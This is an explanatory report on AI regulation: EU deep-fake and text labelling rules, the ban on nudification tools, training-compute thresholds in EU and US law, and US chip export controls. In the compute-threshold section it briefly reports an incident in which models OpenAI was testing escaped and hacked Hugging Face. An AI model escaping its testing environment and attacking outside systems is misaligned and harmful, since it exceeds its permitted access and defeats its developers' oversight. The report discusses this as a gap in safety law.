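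The words "authentic" and "truthful" are alternatives. The European Commission explains that authenticity concerns the content's source or how it was made, while truthfulness concerns whether it is factually accurate. An accurate AI-made re-creation of a real council vote can therefore be a deep fake if viewers would mistake it for footage. This makes the test depend partly on method, since viewers can be wrong about how the scene was made.

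The test considers the foreseeable audience rather than an average viewer. A video may meet it if it would fool children, or older people who know little about AI, and the deployer can foresee that they will see it. The audience's expectations also matter, since people who go to the cinema expect special effects. The table gives some of the guidelines' examples.

| Subject | Deep fake | Not a deep fake |
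|---|---|---|
| Voices | Cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters discussing the news | Cloned voices for fictional characters, if nobody is deceived about the narrator |
| Products | AI-made picture that makes a product look better than it is | Real car in front of an AI-made background |
| Films | De-aged or digitally recreated actors | Real actors in front of an AI-made prairie |
| Famous places and people | Two real footballers outside what looks like a stadium | A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower |

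The sphinx needs no visible label because nobody would believe it is real, and the same is presumably true of the candidate on a dinosaur. The generator's provider must still mark the file in both cases. The two product examples differ in whether they would mislead buyers about the product, and consumer law already applies that test to advertisements made without AI.

Makers of satire, art and fiction must still disclose a deep fake, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Under this rule, the Harris parody probably wouldn't have needed the enormous disclaimer that California required. The satire has to be evident, though, and a deep fake that is partly informative needs the ordinary label.

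### Text that nobody checked

Article 50 also requires a label on AI-generated or AI-altered text that a deployer publishes to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. The text needs the label even if it is accurate. The requirement covers a weather service's AI-written storm warning but not an AI-written fantasy novel.

The deployer can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission requires the reviewer to know the subject and at least check the facts, so correcting the grammar isn't enough. If AI makes substantive changes to an article after the editor has approved it, the publisher loses the exception. An AI-written safety warning can go out without a label if a public official has approved it.

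The exception makes the label more useful. If every AI-written article had a label, readers would learn from it only how the article was made. With the exception, a label also suggests that no editor checked the article properly. A human reporter's careless article still needs no label. The exception is hard to enforce because an article looks the same whether an editor spent an hour on it or ten seconds, so an inspector has to examine the publisher's procedures.

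### The same picture without a label

Suppose a realistic fake photograph shows a mayor accepting an envelope of cash. The table lists what Article 50 requires, depending on who made the picture and how.

| Who is involved | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign consultant using an AI generator | Required from the generator's provider | Required from the consultant |
| Campaign consultant using ordinary editing software | Not required | Not required |
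| Private person using an AI generator for fun | Required from the generator's provider | Not required |
| Platform that only distributes the picture | Not required | Not required |

Voters would be equally deceived in every row. The consultant can avoid the label by spending an afternoon with ordinary editing software, though this is harder with a convincing video than with a still picture.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), partly covers the hand-made version. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to reduce systemic risks, such as damage to elections, and suggests prominently marking deceptive media as one way to do so. The European Commission points out that this provision applies whatever tool someone used, so it could cover the slowed speech. But marking is only one possible measure, so the DSA doesn't guarantee a label on any particular video.

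The European Commission applies the exemption for private people even to deep fakes that they make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. Someone who regularly makes money from an activity counts as professional, so the owner of the page that posted the fake video from Haifa might well have had to label it if the page regularly made money. The owner's location in the Philippines wouldn't have mattered, because the Act covers deployers abroad who foresee that people in the EU will see their deep fakes. An unpaid enthusiast who made the same video could post it without a label, even if it reached as many people.

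The gap for platforms is probably the most serious. A platform that only distributes other people's content isn't a deployer, and Article 50 doesn't oblige it to preserve providers' marks, though the European Commission strongly encourages this. The audits described earlier found that platforms strip most of these marks. The public can therefore see an unmarked picture even if its provider complied fully with the Act. The DSA may give the largest platforms a reason to keep the marks, since they need to find deceptive content to manage its risks.

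### Banning the tool as well as the act

In January 2026, after Grok generated non-consensual intimate images on X, 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on nudification apps, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, said that "police investigation of perpetrators after the damage is done is not enough" (Sumsub, 2026).

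The DSA could not fill this gap alone. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the DSA can cover an AI tool built into a platform, as Grok is, but not a standalone nudification app. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendment through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that lawmakers saw it as a chance to close the gap.

Since 2 December 2026, the ban has applied to AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, or realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Under the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted, a provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended for making such material. A provider of a general image generator can also break it if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome"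 and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Deployers break it only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

Intended purpose is a use-based trigger. The condition for general generators is closer to a capability-based trigger, since an inspector can test what a system produces and whether the result can be reproduced. The condition excludes results that need significant technical modification, which should protect a provider whose model someone else has substantially rebuilt. The law also allows legitimate tests for child abuse material where national law provides a defence. Without this allowance, a company would struggle to check whether its safeguards worked.

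The European Parliament and Council suggest that providers of general generators use safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely, but it is unclear what counts as sufficient. A filter that stopped 99.9% of 100,000 abusive requests a day would still let 100 through. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so providers must comply before they have final guidance.

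The best reason to target the tool is that the Act doesn't apply to many of its users. A teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate is probably acting in a purely personal capacity, so the ban on use doesn't apply. Criminal law may apply, but it differs between countries. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* reports that Germany then had no specific offence for such deepfakes, though its justice ministry was drafting one. An app may have thousands of such users but only one provider, and fixing or removing the app prevents pictures that courts couldn't erase later.

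The ban also depends on consent to making the picture, so it can apply to a provider whose users never share anything. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act, by contrast, requires publication or a threat to publish. The EU's test of realism also differs, because it depends on whether the person's face, voice or body seems credible, however absurd the setting. Adding a flying elephant would therefore not help a defendant, and presumably neither would an "AI-generated" label.

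The AI Act still doesn't cover somebody who pastes a classmate's face onto a naked body by hand. That omission is easier to defend here than for political fakes, because making a convincing picture by hand takes skill and time. Using a nudification app takes neither, so banning the app should prevent many pictures that its users wouldn't otherwise make. A more worrying substitute is a generator that people have already downloaded and can run at home, because the provider can't add a filter to their copies. The European Parliament and Council accept that the corrective measures they can reasonably expect from a provider depend on how it released its system, including as open source.

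### The first months of enforcement

Companies that must mark or label AI-made media can follow a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

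Signing makes supervision more predictable. In *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the European Commission promises that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Other companies must show that their own measures are equally adequate, and they should expect more requests for information. The number of signatories is a poor measure of how much content is marked, because the Commission also invited companies that sell marking and detection technology to sign, and signatories can opt out of parts of the code.

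Early compliance looks mixed. Most of the AI-made files in the September audit carried a machine-readable signal, but Indicator and WITNESS found that many providers had no public detector. Those providers may not have been breaking the law yet, because generators on the market before August had until 2 December to comply.

There is hardly any enforcement to judge yet. By 5 December 2026 the visible-label duty had applied for four months and the ban on nudification for three days. National authorities supervise most systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises those that are part of a very large platform, which should include Grok on X, and those whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can inspect offices, demand access to a system and fine the company. AlgorithmWatch, writing about platforms, wants the Commission to act faster and more consistently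 and to impose substantial fines.

Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and fines for failing to mark AI-made output can reach €15 million or 3%. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the maximum is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small companies. A nudification app with a turnover of €1 million risks a fine of at most €70,000, which its owner might treat as a business expense. The authorities' power to take the app off the EU market may deter such an owner more, if the authorities can find the company behind it.

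## Training compute thresholds

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which underlie products such as chatbots and coding assistants. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. American laws on the same subject set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Both thresholds are proxies for capability, since more computation has usually produced a more capable model.

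### Counting the arithmetic

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them as the model works through text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts the next token (a multiplication and an addition), and in about four more when the computer works out how to improve the parameters. So, for a model that uses every parameter on every token,

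training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The table applies this to three well-known models.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Over the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |

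Meta's models are dense, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model far over the threshold.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware it used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 4,000 chips would need about three months to reach 10^25. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the developer also has to know what share of full speed they reached. Heim and Koessler found no standard method of measurement, but thought the details weren't critical while the largest training runs were growing fourfold every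 year. For a developer whose estimate is 1.1 × 10^25, however, those details could determine whether the model is above or below a 10^25 threshold.

### What goes into the total

The formula covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning to improve how it answers. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving these later stages out. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and many companies might fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring it would take a lot of work and barely change the total.

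The EU also counts compute used in later stages of training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, quotes the AI Act's preamble, which counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that another model writes). The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models follow the preamble, so reinforcement learning counts too.

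The guidelines also use compute to decide which models are general-purpose. As a rough test, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, however much compute its training took. Providers of models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP have lighter duties, mainly about documentation and copyright.

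A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold, treating a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a separate covered model.

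The EU's one-third allowance is generous enough to permit large gains in capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, describes how DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model. The extra training raised the model's score on a hard school mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using only about a fifth as much compute as the original pre-training. If another company had done this to DeepSeek's model, the EU's rule of thumb would have treated that company as merely a user of the model.

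### What each threshold triggers

The table compares three laws with compute thresholds and one American order that is no longer in force.

| Rule | Threshold | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 to 55 | 10^25 FLOP | None | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Tell the government about training, security and safety tests |
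| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which from 2028 will also require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the common elements of the three state laws.

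In the EU, the threshold creates a rebuttable presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model doesn't pose that risk despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's threshold is a definition, so a developer can't rebut it.

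The American order set a lower threshold for biological models because of a judgment about harm. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences needs far less compute than a chatbot to become useful to someone designing a pathogen. A single threshold would have been far too high for these models or far too low for the rest.

A law that applies to models above a compute threshold may not cover every accident involving them. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. California's SB 53 reportedly didn't apply (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death,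 injury or an increased risk of catastrophe, which may be why it didn't cover the hack. If so, a condition based on harm narrowed a duty that is triggered mainly by how a model was made.

### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely. They rely partly on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's training compute and how well it predicts text. Better prediction tends to bring better performance on practical tasks, including dangerous ones such as hacking. More capable models also attract more users, who depend on them more heavily, so a failure does more damage.

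Training compute may track danger less closely than other measures, but it is known earlier because a developer has to plan its use of chips before training starts. A law can therefore require the developer to secure its computers before they hold a model that could be stolen.

Sudden gains in ability during training add to the case for early duties. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that, in the development of GPT-3, models could barely add or multiply until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then improved suddenly. Some researchers think such jumps come from how the tests are scored, since a model that gets nine out of ten digits right still fails an arithmetic question. But the person affected usually cares whether the answer is right, so a jump in the score can be a real change in what people can do with the model.

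Compute is also expensive, so a threshold tends to spare small developers. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, runs at 40% of that in practice and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10^25 FLOP then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, and reaching 10^26 costs about $140 million. A well-funded start-up can reach the lower threshold but not the higher one, while a university laboratory falls well short of both.

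A developer could try to stay just under a threshold, but Heim and Koessler reply that using less compute normally makes a model less capable and therefore less risky. That argument holds for large reductions in compute but is weaker for small ones. A developer that expects to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could get down to a threshold of 10^25 by dropping a sixth of its training data, and the model would probably lose very little capability.

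### Who checks the number

Outsiders can in principle verify a training run by monitoring data centres. But Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU and the United States have relied on developers' self-reported figures. Neither has established an independent technical way to check them.

The most practical check uses records that cloud companies already keep for billing, such as how many chips a customer rented and for how long. This check doesn't work for developers who use their own data centres or customers who split a job among several cloud companies. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns of power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a classifier that did so with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise the work.

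A counter built into each chip would be more reliable. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years to get enough of the chips into use. Until then, a regulator could compare a developer's figure with its electricity bills and chip purchases, which would expose a tenfold understatement but probably not a 20% one.

### Hooker's objections

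Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, wrote the best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Cohere summarised it for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The company sells AI models, so it has a commercial interest in how laws define which ones need supervision. Hooker disputes two inferences behind thresholds, from compute to capability and from capability to risk.

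Developers can make a model more capable without using more compute, for example by removing duplicates from its training data, choosing a better design or letting it use tools. Cohere points out that Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. The gap in compute was smaller, only about fivefold by the formula above, because Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The comparison still supports Hooker, but less strongly than a 22-fold gap in compute would.

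Risk also depends on facts that have little to do with capability, such as where people use a model and how carefully its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Cohere contrasts compute with birth weight, which doctors use as a threshold for extra care because evidence links it directly to a baby's health. No comparable evidence supports any particular number of FLOP. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP may be as dangerous as one trained with more, or more dangerous.

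Cohere also thought the thresholds were so high that existing models were unlikely to reach them, which would leave present dangers unsupervised. In July 2024 the American threshold was that high, but the EU's was not. In a later forecast, Kumar and Manning use an estimate of 5 × 10^25 for Google's 2023 model Gemini Ultra, which is above the EU's threshold.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but they reply that Hooker misjudged what the thresholds are for. In their scheme, a developer whose model crosses a threshold must notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results determine which safeguards it needs. Any precautions that apply before the tests should end if they prove unnecessary. They also think most AI rules, such as those on hiring software, shouldn't depend on compute.

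The main disagreement is about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, and Heim and Koessler seem right on this point. Testing a harmless model wastes some money, but banning it because of its FLOP count would be hard to defend. However, their answer deals only with harmless models above the threshold. A dangerous model below it still escapes closer scrutiny, and keeping the consequence of crossing mild doesn't change that.

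### Cheaper ways to improve a model

Developments since 2024 have made under-inclusion a bigger problem. Pre-training used to take 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Developers now get large improvements from reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before it answers.

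Epoch AI's main example is OpenAI's o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute. It scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 50%. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer, but Epoch AI thinks the same amount of extra pre-training would hardly have changed either score. Reasoning training improved performance far more per FLOP than pre-training, but the EU's total counts both equally.

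The problem may shrink as developers use more compute for reasoning training. Epoch AI estimated that they were increasing this compute tenfold every three to five months, and once it makes up a large part of the total, it will push more models over the thresholds. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute is less sound now than when they gave it, because it would leave out a stage that can transform a model.

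Distillation creates a different gap. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" to imitate it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Most rules count only the student's own training. A teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP might therefore be distilled into a student that has much of the same ability but took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below every threshold in the table.

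New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This rule is harder to enforce than a FLOP threshold because officials have to find out which model another was distilled from, and the original model may belong to someone else.

Developers also spend compute on reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and on generating artificial tasks for the model to practise. Epoch AI notes that rules mostly ignore the reward models. A regulator could count both, but nobody knows how much each contributes to what a model can do, so including them wouldn't necessarily give a better proxy.

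### Computation after training

A training threshold does not count the compute people use to run a model. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which researchers gave AI agents different token budgets for the same task. An agent here is a model that works through many steps by itself, and its budget limits how much it can read and write.

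In AISI's tests of hacking skills, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. No model completed one exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the researchers allowed at least 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software engineering results by about 25%.

AISI also estimated the longest hacking task, measured in human working time, that a model could complete at least 80% of the time. For the best current models, this rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million, without any retraining.

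Running a model takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. An agent that uses 100 billion parameters on each token would need roughly 10^19 FLOP for 50 million tokens, which is a millionth of the EU's training threshold. Anyone with access to the model and enough money can add that much compute, and regulators can't determine from training compute alone which users will.

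More running time doesn't help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual token budget. Extra tokens helped most where an agent could check its own work, for instance by running a program to see whether it crashed. This is a particular problem for security, because a hacker's agent can usually check whether a break-in has worked.

These results also weaken the case for capability-based triggers, because a tester who stops an agent at 2.5 million tokens may report that a model is safe when a determined user could do much more with it. A compute count made before training at least doesn't depend on the tester's budget.

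### What 10^26 FLOP buys each year

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less pre-training. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the time it takes for the necessary compute to fall tenfold is

years = log(10) / log(g)

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train could be matched with 10^25 after about 1.3 years. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites older research that found a much slower rate, equivalent to doubling the available compute every nine months. At that rate, the same tenfold reduction takes two and a half years. The table shows the compute needed to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP in year zero.

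| Year | Sixfold gain a year | Doubling every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. At the faster rate, a model that would have just reached California's threshold then would take about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026, so its developer could build it while staying well below the threshold. This assumes the developer knows the new methods, and a few companies may keep the best ones secret for a while. Heim and Koessler expected such gains to weaken the proxy gradually. At a factor of six a year, a threshold revised every three years will be too high by a factor of about 200 just before each revision.

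### Most Claude models were under 10^26

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the best evidence that this has already happened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He said that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute to recent progress, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute were usually too high.

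The disclosure surprised people who estimate training compute. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), says he had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and now thinks several of them took less than 10^26. Another participant reports a clarification that the disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning. Nesov also points out that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. If well-informed outsiders can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a regulator shouldn't expect to catch a false report just by studying a company's products.

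If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, the effect on a law with a 10^26 FLOP threshold depends on whether its duties apply to the model or the developer. Suppose a company releases six models this year, one trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the others with 5 × 10^25 each. Next year it releases six new models that match these in capability but use a sixth of the compute. The table shows how many models each kind of law would cover.

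| The law covers | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^26 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| All models from a developer that trained one above 10^26 that year | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| All models from a developer that has ever trained one above 10^26 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Models above 10^25 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

A law that depends on the developer's history is the most stable for this company. But a newcomer that starts next year with the more efficient methods and builds six equally capable models would never cross 10^26 operations, so the law wouldn't cover any of them. The older company would have duties that an equally dangerous competitor didn't have.

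SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the training compute threshold, so a single large run appears to be enough, even if the company never releases the model. But the reports a developer must publish before a release and the incidents it must disclose concern its frontier models. Anthropic is therefore probably a frontier developer because of its largest models, but those duties apparently didn't cover most of the Claude models people used in 2026. A company can choose to treat its smaller models the same way, but the statute doesn't seem to require it.

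The EU's threshold is a safer fit for now. A model can be well under the American threshold and still exceed the European one of 10^25 FLOP, though Kaplan's figure doesn't show whether any particular Claude model did.

### Too many models above 10^25

The same EU threshold may soon cover more models than the Commission can usefully supervise. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025. They projected how much compute the world would use for AI, estimated the share that would go into training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023.

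Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, with a middle estimate of 165. They forecast that 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26 FLOP, a threshold they chose because a US export rule used it to control model weights. The AI Act would not impose duties for all of these models, since some developers won't offer theirs in Europe.

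Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar forecast with a different method. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 estimate ranged from about 10 if investment disappointed to about 80 if it boomed. Epoch AI counted DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because they share a pre-training run, so a regulator that treats every version separately would have more models to oversee.

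Both forecasts depend on outside estimates of training compute, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that some of these estimates are too high. The number of models above 10^26 may therefore grow more slowly than forecast. Laws that use the 10^26 threshold would then be easier to administer, but only because they would cover fewer of the capable models.

### The dispute over raising the threshold

A draft US federal bill uses the European threshold, treating models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attributed the bill to Anthropic and criticized it in October 2026, predicting that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that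 he added in late November that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that big laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

Sacks has a point about small companies, because 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million on the assumptions above, and the price will keep falling as chips improve. A revenue test like those in California and New York would protect start-ups without changing the threshold, but it would also exempt a small company that had built something dangerous.

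The comparison with leading models is less convincing. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer using the best methods of December 2026 can get as much from 10^25 FLOP as a developer in December 2023 could get from about 2 × 10^27. So a model far behind today's best can still be more capable than any that existed when EU negotiators agreed on the threshold. And if most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, then 10^27 isn't typical of leading models either.

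European officials face the same choice. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption of systemic risk from most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the world's most capable models at the time.

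Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower and to raise a compute threshold. Better efficiency is a reason to lower it, because models then need less compute to gain dangerous abilities. Evidence that models of a certain size are harmless is a reason to raise it, as is the growing number of small developers who can afford to reach it. Which reasons should take priority depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule exists to find models that could help somebody make a weapon, the threshold has to fall as the compute needed for that ability falls. If it exists to show officials the newest and least understood models, the threshold should rise as frontier models use more compute.

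For the second purpose, Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their middle forecast, it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, so a regulator could plan its staffing. But officials would need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. A model could also drop out of scope when a competitor trained a bigger one, even though it was no less dangerous than before.

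For the first purpose, a regulator needs a measure that accounts for efficiency. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. More efficient methods lower the loss just as extra compute does, so improvements in pre-training alone wouldn't make a limit on loss outdated. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that pre-training loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A regulator relying on it would have missed the improvement in DeepSeek's model from 10% to 71% on the mathematics competition.

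## Export controls on chips and model weights

Training AI requires chips, so a government can try to limit what a rival trains by restricting its access to them. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the rules. BIS wants to keep American technology out of Chinese weapons and surveillance systems, but an exporter can break the rules without any weapon being built. Depending on the rule, a chip may be restricted because of how fast it calculates, how it was made, or who will use it and for what.

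### How fast a chip calculates

BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula doubles it because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Many chips do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives such a chip the same score at either length.

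Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for its H100. That figure assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero. BIS doesn't count this shortcut, which leaves 1,979 trillion operations and a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 296 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368.

The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's modern silicon in square millimetres. Both chips have about 814 square millimetres of it.

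| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 terabytes a second | 4.0 terabytes a second |

A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more is controlled whatever its performance density. A data-centre chip with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 is controlled if its density is at least 1.6, and one with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is controlled if its density is at least 3.2. Nvidia obviously designed the H20 to fall below these limits, since its TPP is 32 points under 2,400 and its density is slightly under the limit for its range.

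Without the density test, a manufacturer could split a powerful chip into several small ones, each with a total processing performance (TPP) under 4,800, for the customer to wire together. A designer can still lower the density by spreading the same speed over more silicon, but the extra silicon gets expensive. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,700 would need more than 2,900 square millimetres to pass the test, the area of about three and a half H100s.

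### Chips built to fit the limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned Nvidia and AMD by letter in August 2022, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The October limits covered a chip only if it both scored 4,800 or more on total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with the connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 kept the H100's full TPP, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

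The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced these limits with the present ones. It removed the test of connection speed, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences, and Nvidia then designed the H20. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds by arguing that avoiding them reduces capability. Their argument applies more strongly to the H20 than to the H800, because the H20 has 85% less arithmetic speed than the H100, while the H800 lost only some speed in moving data between chips.

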